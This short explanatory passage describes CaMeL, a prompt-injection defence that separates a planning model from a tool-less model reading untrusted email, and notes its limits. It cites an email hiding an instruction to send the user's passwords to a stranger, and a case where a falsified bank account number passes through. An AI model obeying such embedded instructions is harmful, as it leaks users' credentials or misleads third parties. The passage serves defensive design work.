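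Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the latest email from Anna and send the summary to Ben. One model receives only this request and writes a short program that fetches the email, has it summarised and sends the result to Ben. A second model reads the email, but it has no tools and can only return text. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks which data came from an untrusted source. If the email contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to a stranger, the second model may be fooled, but it cannot add a step to the program or change the recipient. CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, works this way.

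The guarantee is that untrusted text cannot influence the actions the rules protect. It holds for attacks of any length or wording, provided the software enforces the rules correctly and the rules cover every dangerous action. It does not ensure that the summary is true. Anna's email could cause the second model to report a false bank account number, and Ben would receive it from a source he trusts.

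The rules also make some tasks harder. If the user asks the assistant to do whatever the email requests, the plan has to depend on untrusted text. The system must then either refuse or ask the user to approve each step, and a user who approves without reading removes the protection.
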